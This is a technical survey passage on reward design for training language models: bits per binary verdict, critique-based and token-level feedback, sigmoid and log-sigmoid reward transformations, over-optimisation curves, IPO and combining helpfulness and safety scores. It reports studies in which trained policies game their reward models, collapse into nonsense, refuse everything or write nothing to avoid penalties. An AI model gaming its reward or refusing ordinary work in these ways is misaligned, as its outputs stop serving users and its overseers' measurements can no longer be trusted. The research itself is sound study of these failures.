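Information theory puts a ceiling on what one verdict can teach. If a response passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail verdict carries on average

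H(p) = −p · log2(p) − (1 − p) · log2(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail reward gives an average of 1 bit when the pass rate is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%, however long the response. At 1%, a success gives 6.6 bits, but only about one try in a hundred succeeds. *sft v rl* (2025) collects researchers' replies to this argument, including the point that a one-in-a-million success should change the weights more than a one-in-ten success. Under GRPO, a 1% pass rate also means that all eight responses in a group of eight fail 92% of the time, in which case every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

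Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* compares this with supervised training, where every token of a model answer is a target. If responses run to thousands of tokens, reinforcement learning provides roughly a thousandth as much information per token. One of the lab's runs used 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The lab therefore expected a very small set of trainable weights to be enough. On Llama 3.1 8B, training an add-on of about 3 million parameters with right-or-wrong rewards worked as well as training all 8 billion. This is consistent with the bound, but it shows only that a small change to the model was enough.

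The bound is a weaker guide to learning speed than it seems. In the toy case above, finding the one choice that matters among 1,000 takes about 10 bits. A learner that ruled out every choice inconsistent with the verdicts so far would almost certainly have found it after 20 responses. The policy gradient needed about 1,000 responses to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, mostly because its update uses the verdicts inefficiently.

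How much the model learns from a verdict also depends on what the verdict is about. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL*, a blog post, considers a model that has to memorise one of N values. If the model is shown the value, it receives log2(N) bits at once. If it is told only "right" or "wrong", the number of guesses it needs grows in proportion to N. For 1,024 values, it needs about 500 guesses, because the first verdict carries only about 0.01 bits on average. If the single-bit verdict were "too high" or "too low" instead, the model could find the value in about ten guesses by halving the range each time.

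The bound also leaves out what the policy has already learned. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls the success of reinforcement learning a puzzle, given that one reward may cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning probably works partly because a pretrained model can already do most of the task some of the time. Ten bits are enough to select one of a thousand existing habits, though far too few to teach the model arithmetic.

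A reward model's score can carry more than a bit, since it takes many values. Sixteen distinguishable levels would allow up to 4 bits.

### Finer scores and scores for tokens

Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language*, tested whether more reward levels help. Their models, mainly Qwen2.5 14B, had to call software tools using the user's language, so that a Spanish order for "pan sin gluten" is not sent as "gluten-free bread". They trained with GRPO on three rewards, keeping the model and settings fixed. The first reward had three possible values (at most 1.6 bits), the second had six (at most 2.6 bits), and the third averaged a separate grade for every argument in the call. The share of fully correct calls was 43.3% with the first reward, 51.0% with the second and 55.3% with the third. All three rewards give a single number per response, so some of the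 apparent limits of scalar rewards come from using too few levels.

The next step is to give each token its own advantage in the update, instead of one for the whole response. Chauhan and colleagues tripled the reward on the tokens inside arguments. With GRPO, correct calls went from 55.3% to 55.9%, and with PPO they collapsed from 45.4% to 25.9%. Plain supervised training on the correct calls reached 67.4%. (The paper also gives GRPO 66.9% in a comparison whose settings look the same, so small gaps here mean little.)

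Pala, Toh and Poria (2026), in *GRAIL*, changed how credit is divided among tokens without adding any feedback. Their method uses the gradient of the final answer's log-probability to estimate how sensitive the answer is to each earlier token, and gives the more sensitive tokens a larger share of the response's advantage. They trained each of five models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, twice on the same mathematics problems, once with GRPO and once with the new weights. With the new weights, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 3.6 points higher, and 28 of the 30 individual scores improved. The reported significance (p of about 10⁻⁸) treats those 30 scores as independent, although they come from only five pairs of trained models. Both versions used the same data and nearly the same compute, since the method adds only a forward and a backward pass per response, so the gain, if it holds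 up, comes from credit assignment alone.

Scoring each step of a response separately would also add information, but someone has to supply the scores. *RAPID* (2025), which presents a training method for small models, omits such process rewards, citing DeepSeek's experience that it is hard to predict whether a half-finished answer is on the right track. *Text2Grad* (2025) derives scores for parts of a response from written critiques. It matches each phrase of a critique to the span of the response it refers to, trains a reward model to predict scores for those spans, and updates the policy span by span. In the paracetamol response, a critique of the limit would lower the probability of that one sentence.

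### Reward models that write

Each pair in ordinary preference data includes a whole chosen response, but the Bradley-Terry loss trains the reward model only to score it above the rejected one. In *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (AAAI 2025), Zhou, Ji and colleagues instead train the reward model to generate text. It learns to produce the chosen response from the prompt and the rejected response, and to copy the chosen response when given it as input.

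To score a new response, the reward model writes its own version. Every token of the response gets +1 until the two texts diverge. After that, a token gets −1 if the reward model would have written something else at that point, and 0 if it agrees. Suppose the policy writes "Adults can safely take any amount daily" and the reward model's version starts "Adults can safely take up to". The first four words get +1 each. "Any" gets −1, "amount" gets 0 because it is the natural word after "any", and "daily" gets −1 if the reward model would have stopped there. The token scores show where the answer goes wrong, but they add up to +2, so a single score for the whole response would be positive even though the advice is dangerous.

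Zhou and colleagues compared PPO on these token scores with PPO on an ordinary reward model, using Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on safety dialogues and two kinds of summary. GPT-4 judged the results. Token scores won by an average of 76.9% to 23.1% over the six pairings. When they summed the token scores into one number per response, the average was still 73.5%. Most of the advantage therefore came from a better-trained reward model and survived the return to a scalar. On the safety dialogues, however, the token scores made a large difference to usefulness:

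| Training | Usefulness score, 2B | Usefulness score, 7B | Safety win rate, 2B | Safety win rate, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | −3.45 | −2.65 | 50% | 50% |
| PPO, ordinary reward model | −9.57 | −12.23 | 59% | 60% |
| PPO, written feedback summed | −9.16 | −8.22 | 71% | 64% |
| PPO, written feedback per token | −4.14 | −4.03 | 88% | 81% |

The ordinary reward model drove the policy towards refusing everything, and the summed scores did the same at 2B. All the methods learned from the same preference pairs, but the writing reward model needs more computing because it generates text for every response it scores, rather than just a number.

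### Training on critiques and second attempts

A critique can contain information that the policy's own samples never would, such as which rule the policy broke. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, use critiques during training to improve first attempts, since users seldom want to guide a model through several drafts. Both of their methods start from an attempt, a critique of it, and a retry that the model writes after seeing the critique.

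The first method trains the policy to produce the retry straight from the original prompt. The retry's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If 10% of first attempts succeed and all the retries do, each retry gets +0.9. Had the baseline been the average of the retries, as in ordinary GRPO, each would have got zero. The second method trains the policy to predict the critique, adding

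−log(probability of the critique, given the prompt and the attempt)

to the usual loss, so that a failed attempt supplies a target for every word of the criticism.

The learner was Llama 3.1 8B and the critic Qwen3 235B, a model with about 30 times as many parameters. These are the scores for first attempts, without any critique at test time:

| Task | Before | GRPO | GRPO with critiques and retries | Trained on retries | Trained to predict critiques |
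|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves puzzles | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Shortest-path puzzles | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Story writing (1 to 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The comparison with plain GRPO is unequal, because that run had no access to the larger model's knowledge. The third column of scores is a fairer baseline, because the policy also received critiques and retried, but was updated on each attempt using only that attempt's reward. Its first attempts mostly did not improve, though on one puzzle they went from 12.5% to 95.0%. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a bare statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, training on retries worked less well, so the content of the criticism mattered. It is harder to tell how much of the benefit came from feedback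 and how much from the larger model's skill, passed on in small pieces.

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, do without the larger model. The policy makes an attempt and receives feedback, such as an error message from a program. The same model then rereads its attempt with the feedback in the prompt, and each possible next token gets

advantage = log(probability with the feedback / probability without it)

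In one of the paper's examples, the model writes a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." If the token that makes the range end at n had a probability of 0.6 originally and has 0.1 with the feedback in context, its advantage is −1.79. A replacement token whose probability rises from 0.3 to 0.8 gets +0.98, even though the policy never sampled it. Tokens whose probabilities don't change get zero.

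On 131 competitive programming problems, Qwen3 8B scored 48.8% when trained this way and 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. This method needed a quarter as many generated responses to match GRPO's final score. Half of the tests used for scoring had also guided the training, so the results reflect progress on those problems more than on new ones.

A second experiment removed the extra feedback. Self-distillation and GRPO both received only right-or-wrong rewards on science questions and tool use, and self-distillation showed the model a successful attempt from the same group as feedback on its failed ones. Each method had five hours on the same hardware. Self-distillation averaged about 70% and GRPO about 67%. Most of that gap comes from one pairing, Olmo 3 7B on chemistry (80.0% against 56.7%), and without it the lead is about 1 point.

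The case for richer feedback is stronger where the policy almost never succeeds. Hübotter and colleagues tested nine programming problems that Qwen3 8B had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 tries. A binary reward is useless on such problems until the first success. Within 2,750 attempts, sampling from the unchanged model found a solution in 41.5% of runs, and training on the error messages found one in 53.2%.

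### Does the feedback become a number anyway?

Song and colleagues object to span scores because they reduce the text to the same kind of numerical signal that ordinary reinforcement learning uses. But the objection also applies to their own methods, which weight retries by a reward and critiques by a log-probability, and to every gradient update, since all updates are made of numbers.

Training methods differ in how much detail about a response's errors they preserve. *STRIDE* (2026), another method for learning from written feedback, starts from the observation that a scalar gives the same value to solutions with quite different errors. Per-token advantages distinguish those errors. At each position in a 1,000-token response, Hübotter and colleagues compute one advantage for each of the 100 most likely tokens and one for all the rest, or about 101,000 in total. These values are not independent,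 because they all derive from a short message and the model's existing knowledge of code, which the message allowed it to apply.

Hübotter and colleagues also tested the objection by averaging all the token advantages of a response into a single number. This version did worse than the full method but still beat GRPO, which also uses one number per response. The averaged number had the advantage of drawing on the error message. Zhou and colleagues' summed scores suggest the same for preference data. Both the point at which feedback is compressed and the information that went into it beforehand matter.

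### What richer feedback costs

A wrong critique can do more specific damage than a wrong score because it can steer the policy towards a particular false claim. Hübotter and colleagues warn that their method may fail on misleading feedback. The method also depends on a model that can use criticism, and it did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5 1.5B. Mixing in GRPO's advantages helped the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B) but slightly hurt the 8B model.

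The compute needed for judging varies widely. Song and colleagues' methods need a critique from a very large model and often a second response, while rereading an attempt adds little to the compute used to write it.

Richer signals also fail in new ways. When a model teaches itself, the teacher can drift along with the policy. Hübotter and colleagues found that training eventually diverged when they let the rereading model, which serves as the teacher, change freely with the policy. The best accuracy in that setup was 36.1%, compared with 50.6% when they kept the teacher close to its starting point. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the negative token scores, the policy could avoid every penalty by writing nothing, and Llama 2 7B did so 86% of the time.

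## What changes when the score is transformed non-linearly?

A developer who has only comparison data can still change what the policy learns by applying an increasing function to each response's score. This preserves the ranking of the responses but changes the gaps between their scores, which affect training. Gaps estimated with the Bradley-Terry model measure how consistently raters prefer one response to another, which is a poor guide to how much they gain from it. Suppose 99% of raters prefer answer A to a mediocre answer, and 99.9% prefer answer B to the same mediocre answer. The scores of A and B then differ by 2.3 points, more than twice the gap between the good paracetamol answer and the refusal, although few users would notice the difference between A and B.

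Most proposals therefore shrink the gaps between high scores. There is another reason to do so, which is that high scores are often wrong.

### Over-optimisation curves

The standard measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the labels. They then optimised a policy against the smaller models, either by best-of-n (drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest score) or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

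The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d · (a − b · d)

PPO: gold score = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. If a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-n does best at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples per prompt. At d = 5, the gain is back to zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using runs with up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for 60,000.

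Simple noise can't produce such a fall. If the small model's score were true quality plus independent noise of the same variance, both normally distributed, a response that scored 2 points higher would on average be 1 point better, and optimizing the score would always help. Halving every gap between scores would correct for the noise, and this has the same effect as doubling β, so there would be no reason to transform the top of the scale non-linearly. The fall means that the policy finds responses that the small model systematically scores wrong.

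The KL penalty, the usual safeguard against overoptimization, did little in Gao and colleagues' experiments except stop the policy sooner. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Removing the reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the PPO formula to DPO-style training, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Transforming the reward might raise the gold score the policy reaches at a given distance, or it might only stop the policy sooner, as a stronger KL penalty does.

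### Deriving the log-sigmoid transformation

Wang and colleagues derive their transformation from an explicit aim: the trained policy should produce the responses that π0 would have given, restricted to the good ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response, given that it is good, is proportional to π0(y) · P(good | y). To make the strength of the selection adjustable, they raise the second factor to a power:

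π_target(y) ∝ π0(y) · P(good | y)^(1/β)

The best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to π0(y) · exp(u(y)/β). If the reward is u(y) = log P(good | y) and β = 1, this policy is π0 conditioned on the response being good.

That leaves the meaning of "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a rater would prefer it to a reference response that is itself good enough. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of that preference as σ(r − r_ref), so the reward should be

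u = log σ(z), where z = r − r_ref

In the paracetamol example, with the refusal as reference, the good answer has a 73% chance of counting as good, the refusal 50% and the harmful answer 27%. With β = 1, multiplying these by the initial shares and rescaling gives 65.5% good answers, 22.4% refusals and 12.1% harmful answers, compared with 79.9%, 14.7% and 5.4% under the raw scores. The transformed reward moves the policy less at the same β, so a fair comparison has to match the two policies on KL divergence. Wang and colleagues therefore used smaller values of β with the transformed reward.

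The transformation changes the ratio of the gaps. The raw gaps were equal, but the good answer is now 0.38 above the refusal and the harmful answer 0.62 below it. The effect is much stronger further up the scale. Wang and colleagues compare two answers that beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the better answer's probability to the other's by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by 1.01. The transformation has little effect at the bottom of the scale, where both rewards give a factor of about 10 between answers that beat the reference 1% and 0.1% of the time.

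Smaller values of β widen the contrast. At β = 0.1, which lies within the range that Wang and colleagues used for both rewards in their helpfulness experiments, the factors for the two excellent answers become 11 billion and 1.09. (A β of 0.1 raises the chance of being good to the tenth power, as if ten independent raters all had to prefer the response to the reference.)

Log-sigmoid is the right function, on this argument, if the aim is to beat a decent reference. A developer who wants the best possible proof or poem has no reason to accept such sharply diminishing returns from higher scores. The aim is easier to accept for chat and safety, and the logarithm is also convenient because scores for several goals can be added.

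### Choosing the reference

The function bends near z = 0, so its effect depends on where zero lies, which comparisons don't determine. Suppose a developer applies log σ to the scores without centring them. If the three paracetamol scores are 11, 10 and 9, they become −0.00002, −0.00005 and −0.00012, which leaves almost no difference between them for the model to learn from. If they are −9, −10 and −11, the transformation hardly changes them.

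Wang and colleagues found that only the combination of centring and the log-sigmoid improved helpfulness over the raw score. Centring alone performed like the raw score, as theory predicts. The log-sigmoid alone, with zero as the reference for every prompt, did worse.

A suitable reference is good but achievable for the policy. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, where a refusal would be a poor standard, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from π0 and used the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. They used two extra models to predict the mean and spread of the scores for each prompt, then calculated the percentile by assuming the scores were normally distributed.

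### The log-sigmoid experiments

Wang and colleagues used PaLM 2 XXS, the smallest model in its family, as the policy, and T5 models with 220 million parameters as the reward models. They trained one reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness, from datasets of 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons respectively. Half of each dataset was used to train the reward model, and the other half provided prompts for training the policy. Wang and colleagues ran PPO for 20,000 steps at each of several values of β, once with raw scores and once with transformed scores.

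Wang and colleagues evaluated the results with two outside models. One was T5-XXL, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The other was PaLM 2 Medium, which compared each response with one from π0 in both orders. In both evaluations, the transformed reward did better on both goals at every KL divergence. At about the same divergence, policies trained with the transformed reward had fewer very low scores and also fewer very high ones.

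Policies trained on raw scores increasingly formatted their answers as lists when the goal was helpfulness, and told users to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer when the goal was harmlessness. Reward models are known to score both patterns highly. Both were much rarer in policies trained on the transformed reward.

The T5-XXL test somewhat favours the transformed reward, because a helpful answer counted as a win if it beat the 85th percentile of π0's responses, the same reference the transformed reward used in training. However, Wang and colleagues report consistent results at other percentiles, and the PaLM 2 comparisons used no such threshold.

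### The sigmoid of the centred score

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a paper that they revised in January 2026, leave out the logarithm. Their reward, Preference As Reward, is

u = σ(r − r_ref)

averaged over up to ten reference responses from the initial policy. It equals the chance, by the reward model's own estimate, that a rater would prefer the new response to one of the old ones. The difference from the log-sigmoid lies almost entirely at the bottom of the scale:

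| Centred score z | Raw | Sigmoid | Log-sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 | 0.002 | −6.002 |
| −2 | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| 6 | 6 | 0.998 | −0.002 |

From 2 to 6, both transformations rise by only about 0.12. From −6 to −2 the sigmoid again rises by 0.12, while the log-sigmoid rises by 3.88, nearly as much as the raw score. The sigmoid therefore barely separates a bad answer from a terrible one. Rescaling β does not repair this. On the raw scale, the drop from −2 to −6 is twice the drop from 0 to −2; for the log-sigmoid it is 2.7 times as large, and for the sigmoid 0.3 times. (The Inada transformation, another proposal, makes the bottom steeper still.)

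Applying a sigmoid to the score can reward reckless guessing. Suppose that on each question it cannot judge well, a policy can give either a vague answer, with a raw score of z = −2, or a confident guess that turns out excellent (z = 6) one time in eight and terrible (z = −6) otherwise. Ignoring the KL penalty, the guess earns an average sigmoid reward of 0.127 and the vague answer 0.119, so training favours guessing. The vague answer has the higher average under both the raw score (−2 against −4.5) and the log-sigmoid (−2.1 against −5.3).

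Averaging over several references reduces the problem if their scores are spread out, because a bad answer then beats a few of them while a terrible one beats none. With references at −4, 0 and 4, the gap between the transformed scores for −6 and −2 grows from 0.12 to 0.29.

Fu and colleagues justify the sigmoid by two design principles. The reward should be bounded, because large rewards destabilize the value model's predictions and therefore the advantages. It should also grow fast at first and then level off gradually. The policy starts close to the reference responses, where z is near 0 and the sigmoid is steepest, so progress is quick early in training and slow later. The ICML 2025 abstract of *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* states the first principle only as an upper bound. The log-sigmoid has an upper bound but no lower bound, so it satisfies only this weaker version.

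The mathematical support for these principles is thin, so the case for the sigmoid has to rest on experiments. One theorem caps the variance of the returns at 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is a factor that discounts later rewards, but the experiments set γ to 1, which makes the cap infinite. (KL terms aside, a final reward between 0 and 1 cannot have a variance above 0.25 anyway.) According to another theorem, the sigmoid minimises the variance of the policy gradient among increasing functions from 0 to 1. The proof minimises the average squared reward for normally distributed z, but that average is about 0.29 for σ(z) and about 0.26 for the flatter σ(z/2), so σ(z) does not give the minimum.

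### The sigmoid experiments

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B with PPO on two sets of prompts, one from UltraFeedback and one from the helpfulness data that Wang and colleagues also used. The reward models agreed with the preference labels on about 70% of the test pairs. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies against the initial policy on held-out prompts after every tenth of a pass through the training prompts.

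These results are for Gemma on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard set of chat prompts, after one epoch on UltraFeedback. The win rates are against the initial policy and are corrected for length. "Best checkpoint" is the stage of training with the highest win rate on the held-out prompts.

| Reward | Win rate, end of training | Win rate, best checkpoint | Average length, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
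| None (initial policy) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% | 2,008 |
| Rescaled by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% | 3,183 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% | 3,096 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% | 1,159 |
| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 70.0% | 1,073 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 72.2% | 1,556 |
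| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 69.4% | 1,207 |

By the end of training, the policy trained on raw scores was writing nonsense, while the one trained on sigmoid-transformed scores had kept all its gains. Asked for an introductory slide about chips in aerospace, the raw-score policy replied with a string of phrases like "captivating cosmic threads". Fu and colleagues claim in their abstract that the sigmoid method leads every competitor by at least 5 points, but its lead over min-max rescaling is 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length correction.

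At its best checkpoint, every method, even plain PPO, reached roughly 69 to 72%. The log-sigmoid scored highest, but its lead is probably not meaningful. The sigmoid's "best" checkpoint scores 1.4 points below its final one, which shows that choosing a checkpoint on one set of prompts doesn't reliably pick the best one for another. The sigmoid lengthened the period in which a developer could safely stop training, but it didn't raise the peak, which Fu and colleagues list as a limitation.

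A longer window of good performance is still useful because picking the best checkpoint requires a judge more reliable than the reward model, and a developer who has such a judge for chat may not have one for, say, medical advice. After two epochs on Gemma, the sigmoid policy was still performing well, while minimum-maximum rescaling and averaged reward models had begun to fail. But on the helpfulness data, Llama 3 8B eventually declined under the sigmoid too, after keeping a win rate above 60% from step 10,000 to step 30,000.

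### Why the log-sigmoid did well in one study and badly in the other

Wang and colleagues found that the log-sigmoid curbed reward hacking at every KL divergence. In the Gemma experiment it let the final policy fall below the initial one, at least on AlpacaEval. (On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, the same policy still scored 4.82 out of 10, above the initial 4.56 and below the sigmoid's 5.06.)

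The design principles suggest the lack of a floor as the explanation, but the two studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Fu and colleagues set the coefficient of the KL penalty to 0.005 for all methods. The smallest coefficient that Wang and colleagues used with the log-sigmoid in their single-goal experiments was about four times as large. Using the same coefficient for both functions also makes the penalty weaker relative to the log-sigmoid, which rises 3.8 times as much as the sigmoid between z = −2 and z = 0.

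Fu and colleagues also used different references for the two functions. They used ordinary samples from the initial policy for the sigmoid, but followed Wang and colleagues in using the 85th percentile for the log-sigmoid. With a higher reference, the function levels off at a higher reward. On Gemma, the win rate under several rewards, including the log-sigmoid, began to fall once the reward model's score passed about 6, but under the sigmoid the score never reached that level. A fair test would give both functions the same references and compare policies at the same KL divergence.

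The sigmoid probably protects against the reward model's errors by slowing training, as the remaining differences in reward shrink towards the noise in each update. The optimal policy can't provide this protection because the KL coefficient is only 0.005. Raising z from 2 to 6 adds only 0.12 to the reward, but dividing that by 0.005 and taking the exponential multiplies a response's relative probability more than ten billion times. If training ever reached the optimum, the policy would therefore exploit the reward model's errors about as thoroughly as it would with the raw score. Slower training is also consistent with a longer window and an unchanged peak.

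### Clipping and rescaling

Some of the benefit comes from reducing the scale of the score, which a linear transformation can also do. Subtracting the minimum and dividing by the range is linear, so for a fixed range it has the same effect as raising the KL coefficient β. If scores span 20 points, dividing by 20 turns a β of 0.005 into an effective 0.1. This min-max rescaling finished within 4 points of the sigmoid. Dividing by the standard deviation, which is smaller than the range, did not prevent the policy from collapsing. Fu and colleagues also raised β from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score, which improved the win rate. The sigmoid still did better at a similar reward-model score, so its shape seems to add something beyond the reduction in scale.

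Clipping the raw score at a fixed ceiling of 5.0 reduced reward hacking, but clipping it to within one standard deviation of the running mean did not. The mean rises as the policy improves, so the ceiling presumably rose too. Even with a fixed ceiling, a score of 5 may not mean the same thing on two prompts. Centring each prompt's scores on the score of a reference response addresses this. Fu and colleagues found that one reference response worked about as well as ten, but that the sigmoid without any reference did much worse.

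### GRPO and other methods that rescale rewards

The sigmoid makes much less difference under GRPO. When Fu and colleagues trained Gemma with groups of five responses, the sigmoid did slightly better than the raw score late in training, before performance collapsed under both. The score and the win rate fell together, so they saw no reward hacking in the sense of a rising score with a falling win rate. Linear rescaling made almost no difference, since GRPO standardises the rewards.

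The standardisation also largely undoes the flattening. Take a group of four excellent responses with centred scores of 3, 4, 5 and 6. The sigmoid squeezes them into the range from 0.953 to 0.998, but GRPO stretches them out again:

| Centred score | GRPO advantage, raw | GRPO advantage, sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.34 | −1.64 |
| 4 | −0.45 | +0.04 |
| 5 | +0.45 | +0.68 |
| 6 | +1.34 | +0.92 |

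The top response is reinforced somewhat less, but the overall update is as strong as it would be for a group that mixed good and harmful answers. Under GRPO, the sigmoid can change the relative spacing of rewards within a group, but it can't weaken the update when all the responses are already good enough.

An increasing transformation of a single score makes no difference to some methods. Best-of-n selects the same response, and a version of DPO that samples two responses and uses a reward model to pick the preferred one produces the same preference pair.

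### IPO and the bounded objective

The same question of spacing arises when there is no reward model. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a general objective that Azar and colleagues proposed. It applies a non-decreasing function Ψ directly to the probability of winning a comparison:

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

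Here y comes from the policy in training and y′ from a fixed comparison policy. *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives the best policy for any Ψ. This policy has the usual form, π0(y) times an exponential, where the reward is the average of Ψ over the comparison responses.

The raw score, the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid are all functions of p, the probability of winning. If the transform Ψ is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), and preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, the objective is the one that underlies ordinary reward training and DPO. If Ψ leaves p unchanged, the result is identity preference optimisation (IPO). With a single reference response, Ψ = log p gives the log-sigmoid. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) writes IPO's reward as the expected chance of beating a response from π0. This is Preference As Reward with unlimited references and true preferences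 instead of a reward model's estimates.

Azar and colleagues were worried about small samples. Suppose only three raters compared the good paracetamol answer with the refusal, and all three chose the good answer. The observed probability is 100%, so its log-odds are infinite. The best policy for this data never refuses, whatever β is, so the KL penalty has no effect. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports IPO's criticism that DPO overfits the data and ignores the penalty when preferences are nearly unanimous. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) traces the problem to DPO's implicit reward, which has no upper limit. Methods that train a separate reward model are less prone to this overfitting. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) recounts the argument that fitting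 a reward model has its own regularizing effect, which DPO loses by leaving the model out.

Under IPO, unanimity is worth at most p = 1. Training can again use recorded pairs, with this loss:

loss = (log(π(chosen)/π0(chosen)) − log(π(rejected)/π0(rejected)) − 1/(2β))²

The loss is zero when the policy has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one by a factor of e^(1/(2β)). This factor is 1.65 for β = 1 and 148 for β = 0.1. If the ratio rises further, the loss grows again and pushes the policy back, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling.

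The guarantee is limited because the loss restrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two responses, as *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* points out. If training cut the probabilities of both the good answer and the refusal to a hundredth of their old values, the loss would not change, and the lost probability could go to any other text. The survey's evidence for IPO's advantage is also modest. It comes from a synthetic problem with a handful of options, on which DPO overfitted and IPO did not. IPO's solution also depends on the comparison policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO for its analysis because the formula for the best policy separates the influence of the comparison policy from that of π0.

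### Larger models and the limits of the data

The experiments with transformed rewards use models of up to 8 billion parameters. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) update the over-optimisation curves with larger models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They don't transform the scores, but their theory is relevant to how much a transformation could achieve.

It treats the responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation s. For a policy whose KL divergence from the initial one is at most K, and which learns from M comparisons, the average gain in true reward obeys

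gain ≤ s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with M has a simple origin. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the policy knows nothing about the others, and the best of N normal draws lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean. Moving the policy further than K ≈ log(pM) therefore brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

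To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the choices of a gold reward model with 70 billion. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 300,000 pairs, and selected responses by best-of-n or by reweighting the policy according to score. The square root of log M fitted the gains with an R² of 97 to 99%, better than M or √M did. If the law holds, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by 10% if p is 1, and by 25% if p is 0.001.

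The bound applies to every policy that learns from the comparisons, however it uses them, so transforming the scores could not raise the bound, only keep training from falling below it. The Gemma results seem to fit this pattern, since peak performance hardly differs while final performance differs enormously. But the theory assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, and reward models are useful because they generalise to responses that nobody has compared.

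## How should scores for several goals be combined?

Developers who want a model to be both helpful and safe often train a separate reward model for each goal. But the policy learns from one number per response, so they have to combine the scores. The rule they use determines how much a gain on one goal can offset a loss on another.

Suppose two reward models score the paracetamol responses. Both sets of scores are centred on a good-enough reference, so the sigmoid of a score is the chance that a rater would prefer the response to that reference. The harmful answer gets a very high helpfulness score because it is direct and confident, and the helpfulness raters didn't check the figure.

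| | Good answer | Refusal | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score | 1 | −1 | 6 |
| Safety score | 2 | 3 | −2 |
| Chance of beating the helpfulness reference | 73% | 27% | 99.8% |
| Chance of beating the safety reference | 88% | 95% | 12% |

### Weighted sums

The simplest rule is a weighted sum:

reward = helpfulness + w · safety

With w = 1, the totals are 3 for the good answer, 2 for the refusal and 4 for the harmful answer. The harmful answer has the highest total because it scores 5 points higher than the good answer on helpfulness and only 4 points lower on safety. With β = 1, the best policy gives the harmful answer 53% of the time, up from 25% under π0.

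A larger weight on safety solves the problem for this prompt. The good answer comes first for any w between 1.25 and 2, the harmful answer wins at smaller weights, and the refusal wins at larger ones. But if the harmful answer to another prompt scored 9 for helpfulness and everything else were the same, the harmful answer would win for any w below 2 and the refusal for any w above 2, so no weight would put the good answer first. A sum of raw scores sets no limit on the helpfulness score, so a high enough score can outweigh any amount of harm.

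### Summing log-sigmoid scores

The log-sigmoid transformation does set such a limit, because it flattens out above the reference. Wang and colleagues extend their derivation of it to several goals by aiming for responses that are good on all of them. If the judgements on the two goals are independent, the chance that a response is good on both is the product of the two chances. The reward is the logarithm of that product, which is a sum:

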